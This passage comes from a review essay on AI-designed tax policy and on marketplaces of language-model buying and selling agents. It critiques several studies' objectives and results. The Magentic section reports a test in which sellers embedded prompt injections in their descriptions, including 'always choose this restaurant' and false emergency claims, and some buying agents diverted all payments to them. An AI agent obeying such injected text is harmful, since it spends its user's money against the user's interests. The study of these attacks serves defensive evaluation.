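Σ_*i* Σ_*j* |*C*_*i* − *C*_*j*| = 2 Σ_*k* (*N* + 1 − 2*k*) *C*_*k*

because the *k*-th richest agent is poorer than *k* − 1 others and richer than *N* − *k*. Putting this into the definition of equality and multiplying by the total number of coins gives

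equality × productivity = Σ_*k* [1 − (*N* + 1 − 2*k*) / (*N* − 1)] *C*_*k* = Σ_*k* [2(*k* − 1) / (*N* − 1)] *C*_*k*

Equality multiplied by total coins is therefore a sum of the agents' coins weighted by rank. With four agents, the weights are 0, 2/3, 4/3 and 2, from richest to poorest. For incomes of 130, 40, 20 and 10 coins, both calculations give 73.3. In a large population, a person's weight is about twice the share of people who are richer, so someone who just makes it into the top 1% has a weight of 0.02.

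The richest agent's coins add nothing to the score. If its income fell from 130 coins to 41 and the others' stayed the same, total output would drop from 200 to 111, but the score would still be 73.3. However, taxing that agent one coin and sharing it equally raises the score by exactly 1, as long as the order of wealth does not change. The 46 coins lost to gaming would therefore lower the designer's score by 46 points.

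A strong optimiser would value the richest agent only as a source of tax revenue and a buyer of the others' wood and stone. It would raise that agent's taxes until a further rise would reduce revenue or cost the gatherers more in lost sales than they gained in rebates, and it would give no weight to the agent's own loss. Some people would accept this as a strict form of concern for the poor, but it is a stronger value judgement than "equality times productivity" suggests, and whoever chooses the objective should know they are making it.

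It also matters that the product leaves out effort. Suppose that under one schedule all four agents end with 50 coins after 20 units of effort each, and under another they end with 51 coins after 24 units. The product rises from 200 to 204, but each agent's utility, by the agents' own formula, falls from about 5.1 to 1.5. Agents might work more, for example, because wood had become cheaper and they had to sell more of it.

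The utilitarian objective would score the first schedule higher, but it protects the richest agent less than one might expect, because its weights add up to 1 and an agent's weight shrinks as the agent grows richer. If four agents hold 10, 20, 40 and 130 coins, the score is 11.82, ignoring effort. If the richest agent gains another 30 coins at nobody's expense, the score stays at 11.82. With fixed weights, it would have risen by about 0.4.

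It is less clear how far the designer used these gaps. Zheng and colleagues found that the designer learned similar tax schedules for both objectives with four agents on the open map. With ten agents the schedules differed, and overall rates were lower under equality times productivity. Ignoring the richest agent's wealth therefore did not lead to heavier taxes overall, probably because the gatherers, whose coins count most, depend on what the builders buy.

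A simple check is to score every schedule on objectives that the designer did not optimise. The 2020 version lists two suitable ones, the plain sum of utilities and the utility of the poorest agent. Total effort and the utility of the richest agent would measure what the product omits. If a schedule does well on its own objective and badly on most of the others, the researcher should suspect a flaw in the objective before crediting the designer with a good schedule.

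### Taxing agents that have not learned to respond

For the same four incomes, complete redistribution scores 200 if everybody keeps working as before. A designer that trains alongside its taxpayers can briefly receive close to that reward after a sharp tax rise, because the agents still behave as they learned to under lower rates. The drop in output doesn't reduce the designer's reward until they adapt. If the designer changes the rates again before then, it may never learn how much output the first rise would have removed.

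The designer could also exploit timing. Suppose a builder stores materials because it expects a low top rate. The designer can see those stocks and could raise the rate at the start of the next year, after the builder has paid for the materials. This would work until the builder learned to expect the increase and stopped storing materials.

The gradual introduction of taxes and the designer's slower learning make such gains less likely but do not rule them out. The published scores cannot show whether they occurred, because Zheng and colleagues averaged them over the last 3,000 episodes of training, although the agents had probably adapted to most of what the designer did by then. A cleaner test would be to freeze the designer, train new taxpayers under its rates until they stop improving, and then measure welfare again.

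A lower score after retraining may mean that the new taxpayers have found better responses, in which case their utility should be higher than that of the old ones. If their utility is also lower, they have probably failed to learn, and the researcher should train them again, introducing effort costs and taxes gradually. Retraining from several random starts also helps, since different groups of taxpayers can settle into different habits under the same rates.

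Both sides also need to adapt in problems other than taxation. Evans and Zeng built a framework called ADAGE that treats agents and their environment as the two sides of a Stackelberg game. They use the same structure for designing policies, fitting simulations to data and training agents to behave robustly.

### Taxpayers of an unfamiliar kind

Retraining identical taxpayers shows whether the designer took advantage of slow learners, but not how it performs when taxpayers' preferences differ from those it was trained on. Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, tested such differences in the AI Economist's economy. They trained designers on taxpayers with the usual η of 0.23 and scored them on taxpayers with other values of η. A higher η makes each extra coin worth less to an agent that already has many. They also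 trained a designer of their own against deliberately unhelpful taxpayers. Scores are equality multiplied by productivity.

| Taxes | η = 0.23 (familiar) | η = 0.11 | η = 0.19 | η = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 |
| American, 2018 | 335 | 637 | 497 | 150 |
| Saez formula | 381 | 597 | 487 | 189 |
| AI Economist | 386 | 628 | 515 | 123 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 |

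When η rises from 0.23 to 0.27, one more coin is worth about 24% less to an agent with 1,000 coins. This change moved the AI Economist from first place to last, behind having no tax at all. Even with familiar taxpayers, it beat the Saez formula by only about 1%, whereas Zheng and colleagues reported 12% for four agents. The experiments may have used different settings, so the smaller gain does not refute the 12% figure, but it is a reason not to rely on it.

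The AI Economist scored only 137 with taxpayers whose η was 0.27, even when Zhao and colleagues trained it on them from the start, so unfamiliarity does not fully explain the collapse. The training method seems to work badly when agents have less reason to earn.

To find bad responses systematically, they used regret, the amount of utility a taxpayer gives up by not choosing its best available action:

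regret_*i* = (the most utility *i* could get, given what the others do) − (the utility *i* gets)

A taxpayer with zero regret is responding perfectly. Their method searches for behaviour that hurts the designer as much as possible while keeping each taxpayer's regret within a set limit. It trains taxpayer *i* on the reward

(λ_*i* *u*_*i* − *u*₀) / (1 + λ_*i*)

where *u*_*i* is the taxpayer's own utility and *u*₀ is the designer's score. A small λ_*i* makes the taxpayer concentrate on harming the designer, and a large one makes it look after itself. The program adjusts λ_*i* during training to control the regret. The designer then learns the taxes that do best against these opponents.

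A small game in the paper's appendix shows why to allow some regret. One option gives the leader 100 points if the follower responds perfectly, but only 50 if the follower's choice leaves it one point short of its own best score. The other option gives the leader 99 in both cases. A designer that assumes its taxpayers are perfectly rational takes the first option and risks half its score to gain one point.

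In the tax economy the method helped, though less than Zhao and colleagues claim. They say their designer came within a standard error of the best on every type of taxpayer, but at η of 0.27 it scored 164 with a standard error of 9, well below the Saez formula's 189. The 15% gain in their abstract matches their designer's gain over no tax on familiar taxpayers, and the AI Economist did slightly better on those taxpayers. Their results were stronger in an abstract four-player game. When the other players tried to reduce its reward, their method scored −53, compared with −232 for ordinary training. But they had kept only the best ten of 20 training runs for each method, and the results for their own method were still noisy.

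Finding the worst response exactly is computationally intractable in general. Zhao and colleagues prove that an efficient approximation exists for a class called smooth games, but their tax experiment replaces the proven procedure with ordinary reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore finds a bad response, but not necessarily the worst one.

For tax gaming, a direct calculation can be more informative. Take the schedule of 0%, 50% and 10% again, and an agent that earns 1,600 coins over ten years. If it earns 40 coins in each lean year and divides the rest equally among *h* good years, it pays

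120 + 48*h*

coins in tax. Ten equal years cost 600 coins, five good years cost 360 and a single good year costs 168. An agent may not be able to build enough houses in one year to reach the lowest figure, but the researcher can add that limit to the calculation. If agents save much less than they could have, either they have not finished learning or gaming costs them something else. The designer's score should then be recalculated with the cheapest feasible timing, because real taxpayers with good accountants may find it sooner than the simulated ones did.

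### Hiding income

None of these checks can uncover evasion, which the AI Economist's rules make impossible. Allowing it would require at least a choice of how much to report, a chance of an audit and a penalty. If an audit happens with probability *p*, and the penalty is *s* times the tax evaded on top of the tax itself, hiding a coin taxed at rate τ brings an expected gain of

(1 − *p*) τ − *p* *s* τ

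This is positive whenever *p* is below 1/(1 + *s*). With a penalty equal to the tax evaded, an agent that cares only about the average outcome would cheat unless the chance of an audit were at least 50%. A risk-averse agent would need less deterrence.

Other simulations do include evasion. Zheng and colleagues cite older models of tax reporting by small businesses, and models of audit programmes in which simulated taxpayers behave as people did in experiments. They object that these models leave out the tax designer's side of the problem. Goumagias, Hristu-Varsakelis and Assael (2018), in *Using deep Q-learning to understand the tax evasion behavior of risk-averse firms*, applied reinforcement learning to the evader, using a neural network instead of a table to estimate rewards.

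In *Investigating Tax Evasion Emergence Using Dual Large Language Model and Deep Reinforcement*, Lazebnik and Shami (2025) combined language models with reinforcement learning to study how an informal economy arises. They argue that earlier work took evasion as given and so could not explain how it begins. Their approach is therefore more useful for testing a tax schedule, since a model that fixes the amount of evasion in advance cannot show whether new rates would increase it.

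A tax designer trained in a simulated economy should see only the income that agents report, as a tax authority does, but researchers should score the designer on the coins that agents actually have. If the score used reported coins, rich agents who hid their wealth would make the economy look more equal, and the designer would have little reason to discourage hiding.

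## Using language models as taxpayers and as the tax designer

The AI Economist's taxpayers need millions of training steps to learn how to respond to a tax. A researcher can instead describe a worker to a large language model in a paragraph, state the tax rates and ask how many hours that worker would choose. The same model can play the tax designer. The designer still sets taxes first and the taxpayers respond, but both adapt through the text in their prompts.

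### How the LLM Economist works

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, usually simulate 100 workers, all played by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Each worker has a fixed skill, drawn at random from a curve fitted to incomes in the 2023 American Community Survey. Each also has an age, an occupation, a gender and a short biography that a language model wrote from population statistics. One worker is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works over 60 hours a week and feels that higher taxes punish success. Another is a 45-year-old teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more. Karten and colleagues sampled these characteristics separately and concede that the links between them are only approximate. For example, the simulation could have the right shares of retirees and high earners but too many high-earning retirees.

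At each step a worker chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. Its income is its skill multiplied by its hours. The program taxes that income and shares the revenue equally. In the simpler version, the worker's utility follows the AI Economist's formula, with income after tax and rebate in place of accumulated coins. The effort cost is ψ *l*^δ, where *l* is hours worked and ψ and δ set how unpleasant work is. A second version, which Karten and colleagues call "bounded", subtracts a fixed penalty whenever the language model classes the worker as dissatisfied with its taxes. In one example, the model classes an entrepreneur with an income of about $180,000 as satisfied because the entrepreneur keeps 68% of its next dollar, above its target of 65%, and pays about 22% of its income in tax, below its limit of 25%.

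The designer starts from a flat tax or the American schedule. After each tax year it can raise or lower the rate in each federal bracket by up to 20 percentage points. Its prompt includes the distribution of incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores and the best schedule so far. Early prompts include instructions to try varied rates, and later ones include instructions to settle on whatever scored best.

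Workers also receive their own history and some help interpreting it. One sample prompt includes the hint that cutting hours reduced the worker's utility, so 10 hours is too few and the worker should work more. The program has drawn the conclusion, and the model only has to act on it. One could test how much the language model contributes by replacing it with a few lines of code that follow the same hints.

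Workers need time to adjust before the designer changes the rates again. With tax years of 8 steps, the simulation reached 62% of the best attainable welfare. It reached 85% with 64 steps and 90% with either 128 or 256. The runs with short years were also shorter overall, but each still gave the designer more than 30 chances to revise its rates, so a lack of attempts probably doesn't explain the difference.

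### How its taxes compared with Saez's

The detailed results of *LLM Economist* show higher welfare under Saez's taxes than under the language model's, although the abstract claims the reverse. With bounded workers and seven brackets, the language model's schedule raised welfare by 93% over 2024 US tax rates, while the schedule labelled "Saez" raised it by 114%. The Saez schedule also raised welfare more in the simpler, three-bracket version.

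Neither rival method was independent of the language model. For seven brackets, Karten and colleagues didn't use Saez's formula but tried a grid of changes to the tax rates and kept the best result. For three brackets they used the formula, but with an elasticity measured around the designer's own schedule. They reply that the formula could not have found the best taxes without this starting point. That is a fair point about the formula, but it also means the comparison mainly shows how much the designer's schedule could still be improved, which was about 10% with seven brackets.

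*Simulating Tax Policy* (Kleiner, 2025), a bachelor's thesis by one of Karten's co-authors, reports the opposite ranking, with the language model ahead of the Saez taxes. Kleiner calculated the Saez taxes from published elasticities for real Americans, whereas Karten and colleagues fitted their elasticities to the simulated workers. This difference probably explains much of the reversal, just as the choice of elasticity explained part of the decline in the AI Economist's lead.

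The 93% gain is also hard to interpret as an economic improvement. Karten and colleagues set the dissatisfaction penalty so that a tax rate one bracket out of line halves a worker's utility. If every worker began dissatisfied and ended satisfied, with the same income and hours, welfare would rise by 100%. The one worker whose utility they plot in detail started about 30,000 units below the level it would have had without the penalty, and recovered nearly all of that. Much of the overall gain may therefore come from removing this penalty, which depends on a language model's opinion of the tax rates. Reporting the effects of income, effort and satisfaction separately would show whether it does.

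The designer's objective has a further gap. It adds up each worker's utility divided by its income before tax:

*W* = Σ_*i* *u*_*i* / *z*_*i*

A worker with an income of 100,000 and a utility of 80,000 adds 0.8 to the score. If higher taxes lead it to halve its hours, so that its income falls to 50,000 and its utility to 45,000, it adds 0.9. The score rises even though the worker is worse off. Kleiner's code treats any income below 1 as 1 to avoid dividing by zero. In his version, utility is income after tax and rebate minus a cost of effort, so a worker who stops working and lives on a rebate of 10,000 adds 10,000 to the score, as much as 12,500 workers who add 0.8 each.

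A strong optimiser would look for taxes that make somebody stop working. Karten and colleagues report that total labour held up under the learned taxes, so their designer does not seem to have done this on a large scale. It may have been too weak an optimiser to find such taxes, in which case a stronger model could produce worse ones.

In another experiment, the workers elected the tax designer. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly voted each other into office and kept their utility at around 8,000, while the third had about 25% less. With 100 workers, the leader changed almost every year, and welfare rose and fell with the quality of each new tax schedule. The rules did not require the majority to exploit the minority. But the danger of majority rule is a standard theme in political writing, so the model may have been repeating a familiar pattern instead of discovering that the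 alliance benefited its members.

### TaxAgent

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives households more to decide. It simulates 50 households over 120 months, and each month a language model chooses how willing each household is to work and what share of its money to spend. Every quarter, each household reviews its past decisions. The program adjusts wages and prices to supply and demand and sets interest rates according to inflation and unemployment.

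The designer receives every household's income and wealth, as well as past tax rates, productivity and equality, then sets seven new rates. Wang and colleagues score it on equality multiplied by productivity, but they don't state this objective in its prompt. They ask only for the society "that you consider best". A high score could therefore reflect the model's own idea of a good society as much as skill at optimising.

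During the first 40 months, TaxAgent scored about the same as the Saez formula and the American schedule. It then scored higher and stayed ahead. Its equality score settled between 0.6 and 0.75. Inflation was about 8% under TaxAgent and lowest under the Saez taxes. Unemployment stayed between 2% and 5% under all three, but exceeded 10% with no taxes. Wang and colleagues present the scores mainly as curves over time and do not say how many runs the curves are based on, so the size of TaxAgent's lead is uncertain.

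The productivity measure is average wealth, which is a poor proxy for output. Households that spend less hold more wealth, even if they produce nothing extra. A tax could therefore raise measured productivity by encouraging saving.

A sample prompt shows six months of the tax designer's decisions. The designer kept the American rates of 10, 12, 22, 24, 32, 35 and 37% for three months, then used 10, 15, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45% for the next three. Six months is a small sample, but the new rates look like the round numbers of a typical progressive tax rather than the result of a search.

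The 2026 papers closest to these two focus on the taxpayers. *EconAI* gives its agents a memory and personas that change over time, while *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* returns to reinforcement learning.

### What prompting gains and what it loses

Kleiner argues for language models mainly because they are flexible. A researcher can give a taxpayer any preference that can be stated in a sentence, such as a willingness to pay for schools but not for waste, and can change it without any training. A trained agent would need a numerical reward for the same preference, and usually a new training run.

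Each step is slow to compute, however. With 100 workers on eight graphics processors, the LLM Economist runs at 0.25 steps per second, so 3,000 steps take a little over three hours. The billion steps in the AI Economist's second training phase would take about 127 years at that speed. Language models shorten training only because they need so few steps, which also gives them little opportunity to search for unusual strategies.

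Karten and colleagues also value the reasons that language models give for their choices, since a trained network's choices come without reasons. A researcher can at least check the entrepreneur's calculation about its 68% against the tax schedule. But a stated reason may not be what produced the decision. A researcher can test this by changing the fact cited in the reason and seeing whether the decision changes. TaxAgent lacks this advantage because its prompts instruct both the households and the designer not to show their reasoning.

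Small changes to the wording of a prompt can affect welfare more than the differences between tax schedules do. When Karten and colleagues removed the instruction to settle on the best rates found so far, welfare fell from 84.9% to 63.0% of the optimum. Removing the instruction to explore reduced it to 77.9%.

The LLM Economist's results also depended on the model used, reaching 90.0% of maximum welfare with Llama, 97.8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 98.2% with GPT-4o. These figures do not show whether the stronger models set better taxes or played workers who responded better. Wang and colleagues tested the designer separately by running it on two other models. It did well in the long run with both, despite a slight drop after month 100 with GPT-4o. They take this as evidence of robustness, but the test does not show what would happen with different households.

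In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated a district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 language-model agents and no tax designer. Replacing the model behind the agents changed every outcome they measured, with the strongest statistical significance that nine matched pairs of runs allow. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect, though they tested this with only six seeds. A tax schedule that works when one model plays the households may therefore fail with another model, even if the households' biographies are identical.

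Language models may also recall tax theory instead of responding to the simulated economy. According to one textbook result, the highest earner should face a marginal rate of zero. If nobody earns more than $1 million, abolishing tax on income above that amount loses no revenue and might encourage the top earner to work more. The poster for *Simulating Tax Policy* reports that the learned schedules did not reproduce this result. That is weak evidence against recall, because economists widely regard the zero rate as impractical, and a model could have learned that from the same textbooks.

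In a more informative validation case on the poster, the best tax rates were 100% in the lower bracket and 0% in the upper one. This makes sense in a tiny economy, because everyone who earns beyond the lower bracket pays the same amount into the common pot and keeps all further earnings. Few texts would recommend taxing the first dollar at 100%, so a model that reached this answer would probably have been responding to its scores. Kleiner says his simulation did reach the exact optimum in small cases. A stricter test would remove the word "tax" from the prompts and check whether the designer still found the same rates.

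Kleiner cites this agreement in response to a broader doubt, that an artificial tax game may be too unlike anything in a language model's training text. He computed the optimum by trying every combination of choices, with 11 options for each bracket and each worker. Two brackets and two workers give 14,641 combinations, but 100 workers give far too many to try. The method therefore cannot be used to check the large simulations, where mistakes are hardest to see.

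Karten and colleagues show that workers' utility stops rising within about 120 steps of a tax change. In the version without satisfaction penalties, the program could easily check whether the workers had also settled on good choices. Each worker chooses only its hours, so the program could try every whole number of hours from 0 to 100 and calculate the worker's regret, which is the utility it loses by not choosing the best one.

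Even that would overlook strategies that span several steps. The LLM Economist taxes each step's income separately, so a worker facing falling marginal rates could pay less tax by alternating long and short hours. But the prompts tell workers only whether to work more or less, which steers them towards steady hours. The agents in Pokhara likewise made little use of their option to set prices, calling that tool about 18 times in some 28,000 tool calls per run. Shi, Frantz and Kimmich (2026) see a similar weakness across simulations with language models, which they say still favour plausible behaviour over strategic reasoning and stable equilibria.

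### Choosing between trained and prompted taxpayers

If language models prompted to act as taxpayers find no loophole, that is weak evidence that none exists. A search for the worst exploit should use trained taxpayers instead. They should be rewarded for what they keep after tax, given every lawful move the simulation can represent, and trained from several random starts.

Language models can still help researchers decide which actions to include. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) describes earlier work that laboriously translated the law into code, then had virtual agents explore everything the code allowed. The paper instead asks a language model for tax strategies, without an explicit search. A researcher could combine the two approaches by asking the model for candidate loopholes, coding the plausible ones as actions, and letting trained agents discover which ones save them money.

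Prompted taxpayers are a good starting point for imitating people, especially if the question depends on attitudes that are hard to write as a formula. Mi and colleagues report a similar division in EconGym's pension task, where reinforcement learning did better at keeping the system sustainable and language models did better at "human-centric objectives". However convincing the taxpayers' biographies are, their behaviour should still be checked against data. Regmi and colleagues' agents spent only 3–4% of a cash windfall, while people typically spend 20–50%, so a designer that relied on such households would misjudge how a rebate affects demand. The results should also hold when the model is changed and when the prompts are reworded.

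Some projects need households that both interpret language and learn by reinforcement. *Think, Speak, Decide* (2025) combines these abilities in the TaxAI economy by using a language model to interpret economic news for households trained with reinforcement learning. For a tax schedule meant for real use, it is safer to also run separate simulations with trained agents and with prompted language models. If the trained agents find a loophole that the prompted households ignore, the researcher should calculate revenue both with and without it.

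## Running a marketplace of language-model buyers and sellers

Buyers and sellers in a marketplace of language-model agents respond to one another, whereas simulated taxpayers respond mainly to the tax designer. The researcher acts as policy maker by deciding what a buyer can look up, who may make an offer and when a sale is final. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built an open-source market of this kind at Microsoft Research and Arizona State University. Each customer has a shopping agent, and each business has a selling agent.

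### One order from search to payment

One simulated customer, Alice Babel, wants a crispy flautas plate for about $10.99 from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent receives this request in ordinary English and writes a search query. The marketplace returns a list of restaurants with only a name and a short description for each. To learn the price and whether there is live music, the agent has to message the restaurants. Each restaurant's agent knows the restaurant's menu and amenities, answers questions, and can send an order proposal that lists items, quantities and prices. Alice's agent completes the purchase by paying for one of these proposals. The marketplace has no reviews, and it gives no refunds, so her agent cannot undo a bad purchase.

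Bansal and colleagues used a program to generate all the customers and businesses for two trades, Mexican restaurants and home contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities. For every customer, the program creates several businesses that sell the right items, but gives only some of them the right amenities. The small market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

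### How the market is scored

A purchase counts only if it meets the customer's whole need. The utility that customer *i* gets from purchase *j* is

*U*_*ij* = *V*_*i* × *F*_*ij* − *P*_*j*

where *P* is the price, *F* is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity and 0 otherwise, and *V* is what meeting the need is worth, set at twice the average price of the items. If Alice's plate sells for $11 on average, *V* is $22. A $10 plate from a suitable restaurant gives her a utility of $12. The same plate from a restaurant without live music gives her −$10, which is worse than buying nothing. At that price an agent has to get about 45% of its orders right merely to break even. Real diners would usually get something out of a meal without music, so the formula exaggerates the harm of a partial match.

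Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases, excluding sellers' profits. Bansal and colleagues compare the agents' welfare with that of three simple rules, each given the list of businesses with the right menu. One rule picks from that list at random, one picks the cheapest, and one picks at random among those that also have the right amenities. The optimal choice is the cheapest business with both the right menu and the right amenities.

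The buying and selling agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20b, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and two small Qwen3 models from Alibaba. Each experiment had five runs.

### More search results, worse purchases

When the marketplace gave each buying agent the three best matches for its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum. When the agents had to write their own queries and page through the results, the proprietary models still beat the two rules that ignore amenities. Qwen3-14B did badly in both conditions. It sometimes stopped before paying, and sometimes bought from several businesses with no apparent reason for choosing them.

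Bansal and colleagues conclude that models approach the best possible welfare only under ideal search. That may be too strong, because Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* blog post reports that GPT-5 also came close with ordinary search, though only when the list of results was short. When the researchers increased the number of results from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, where the best possible welfare was about 2,200, welfare fell for every model. The figures below are approximate readings from Microsoft's text and chart.

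| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

For GPT-5 with 100 results, Microsoft's text gives 1,400, but the lower figure in the chart agrees with the 44% fall that Bansal and colleagues report. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in this experiment, so the fall may overstate the problem for GPT-5 with full reasoning.

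*Magentic Marketplace* describes this in its abstract as performance degrading sharply with scale, but only the length of the list changed, while the number of customers and businesses stayed the same. A market of millions need not produce worse purchases if its search engine puts the right three businesses at the top.

Sending more messages did not protect the agents from losing welfare. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent over 110 messages per customer when it had 100 results, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o sent 5 to 10 and lost much less welfare. Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a long list leads agents to start more conversations with unsuitable businesses, which fills the context window and makes it more likely that the first proposal to arrive is a poor one.

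### Taking the first offer

Buyers usually accepted the first proposal they received. In a test with three competing businesses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it 93.3% of the time in one of the two trades, Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7% and GPT-OSS-20b 80%. GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B always accepted it. Bansal and colleagues summarise this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality.

The size of the bias towards the first proposal is less certain than its existence. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of only 4.5. All these percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, as they would be if each came from 15 purchases, by three customers in each of five runs. If so, moving one purchase from the first proposal to the third would cut Claude's ratio from 14 to 6.5.

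The phrase "over quality" is also stronger than the test supports. In the matching experiment on search position, the three businesses were identical, and the experiment on proposals seems to have used the same design. If so, an agent lost nothing by taking the first proposal. The test shows that agents don't wait for other proposals, which would cost customers money whenever a later one is better.

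Suppose 100 customers each value a meal at $40, and three suitable restaurants can each make it for $12. The quickest to reply charges $24, the next $20 and the slowest $16. If the customers' agents wait for all three offers, they all buy from the slowest. If they behave roughly as Magentic's did, 90 take the first offer, 5 the second and 5 the third.

| | Price | Profit if agents compare | Profit if most take the first offer |
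|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest restaurant | $24 | $0 | $1,080 |
| Second | $20 | $0 | $40 |
| Slowest | $16 | $400 | $20 |
| Customers' total gain | | $2,400 | $1,660 |

The customers lose 31% of their gain. The slowest restaurant also has little reason to compete on price, since cutting its price to $14 would halve its profit to $10. If it replied first, its profit would rise to $360 at the old price, or to $1,080 if it also charged $24. If the quickest restaurant lacked an amenity and the agents failed to check, each of its 90 customers would lose $24 instead of gaining $16.

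Magentic's sellers do not learn from one sale to the next, so nobody has seen them compete to reply first. This is a prediction about what sellers would do once they learned which offers win.

Taking an early offer can be sensible when time is valuable. A customer who holds the $24 offer would save $6 on average by waiting for one of the other two at random, which is worthwhile only if the delay costs less than $6. But Magentic's utility formula does not account for time, so an agent that can keep an offer open never lowers its score by waiting for another.

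### Manipulating buying agents

A business in Magentic writes its own description, which enters the buying agent's context through search results before any conversation starts. Bansal and colleagues used these descriptions to test five tactics against an honest control. Three came from ordinary marketing: invented credentials such as a Michelin listing, invented popularity ("Join 50,000+ satisfied customers"), and warnings of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The other two were prompt injections, which are text disguised as instructions to the model. The simple version told customer agents to always choose this restaurant, while the strong version announced an emergency and claimed that rivals were under investigation for fraud or closed because of *E. coli*.

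| Buying agent | Marketing tactics | Simple injection | Strong injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Little effect | Diverted some restaurant payments |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Diverted all payments | Diverted all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Credentials and popularity worked | Diverted all payments | Diverted all payments |
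| Qwen3-4B | Credentials and popularity worked | Diverted all payments | Diverted all payments |

Qwen3-14B completed so few purchases that its results reveal nothing about resistance.

The customers had not asked for awards or popularity, so under the utility formula even a true claim about either should not have changed a purchase. The vulnerable models therefore clearly failed. The evidence that the resistant models would withstand real sellers is weaker, because each tactic used fixed wording. A real seller could try hundreds of versions and keep whichever brought in the most orders.

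### Project Deal: real goods and unequal agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) ran such a market with real people and goods. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its San Francisco employees and gave each a budget of $100. Its language model, Claude, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell or buy and at what price. Each employee then had an agent that posted, haggled and closed deals on the messaging platform Slack without consulting the employee. Afterwards the employees met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

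Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and belongings. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one run, which used Opus throughout, led to real exchanges, and participants did not learn which run it was until they had completed a survey. That run produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 from more than 500 listed items.

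Anthropic assigned the models at random, so it could compare the same person, and often the same object, under both Opus and Haiku. People with Opus completed about two more deals. The 44 items that sold through Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other sold for $3.64 more on average with Opus. A lab-grown ruby went for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. When Anthropic estimated the effects on sellers and buyers together, an Opus seller received $2.68 more for a given item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These gaps are substantial because the median price was $12. Each participant made about five deals in the real run, counting purchases and sales, so Haiku's disadvantage on price alone would be roughly $14 of a $100 budget.

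These estimates cover only completed deals. Anthropic concedes that they may overstate Opus's skill at bargaining if Opus was better at finding promising trades. Opus was about seven percentage points more likely to sell an item, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Instructions mattered much less than the model. Some participants wanted a friendly negotiator, and others told their agent to start with very low offers. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews, and the difference was not statistically significant once Anthropic adjusted for that. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. Anthropic points out that Imas, Lee and Misra found a clear effect of prompting in 2025, so the effect of instructions remains uncertain.

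The people with weaker agents seem not to have noticed. They rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is balanced, and Opus's at 4.05. Participants also ranked their sets of purchases and sales from the four runs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. That is consistent with no preference, but the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus, because only a split of at least 20 to 8 would have been significant. Participants also saw all four results, whereas a real customer would see only one and have even less chance of spotting a bad deal.

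Random assignment makes the price gap credible within this group, but the 46% who said they would pay for such a service are a poor guide to the public. The participants were volunteers who work for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and they traded with colleagues using a budget Anthropic supplied. The market also had no professional sellers and little reason for anyone to cheat. The gap between strong and weak agents might be much wider in a more adversarial market, since Magentic's weaker models lost every payment to a few lines of injected text.

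Agents can also differ in taste, where neither is clearly better. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotel rooms. Given the same choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and the small model Phi-4 Mini at $393. GPT-5.4 behaved as if one more point of review score was worth $107 a night, while the figures for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano were $222 and $500. The dollar amounts change with the format of the question, but the ranking of models is stable. A customer who switches to a cheaper agent may therefore end up with more expensive hotels, and a test of task completion would show no failure.

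### Changing the order of search results and offers

A researcher can change a market's rules while keeping the same agents and goods, much as a tax designer changes rates. The order of search results is the easiest rule to vary. In Magentic, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose about equally among identical businesses listed first, second and third. Qwen3-4B picked the third one 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

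Kireyev measured the same bias separately from taste. He presented every pair of rooms in both orders and fitted the model

Pr(*A*) = σ(*c* + *f*(*p*_A) − *f*(*p*_B) + (*x*_A − *x*_B) · γ)

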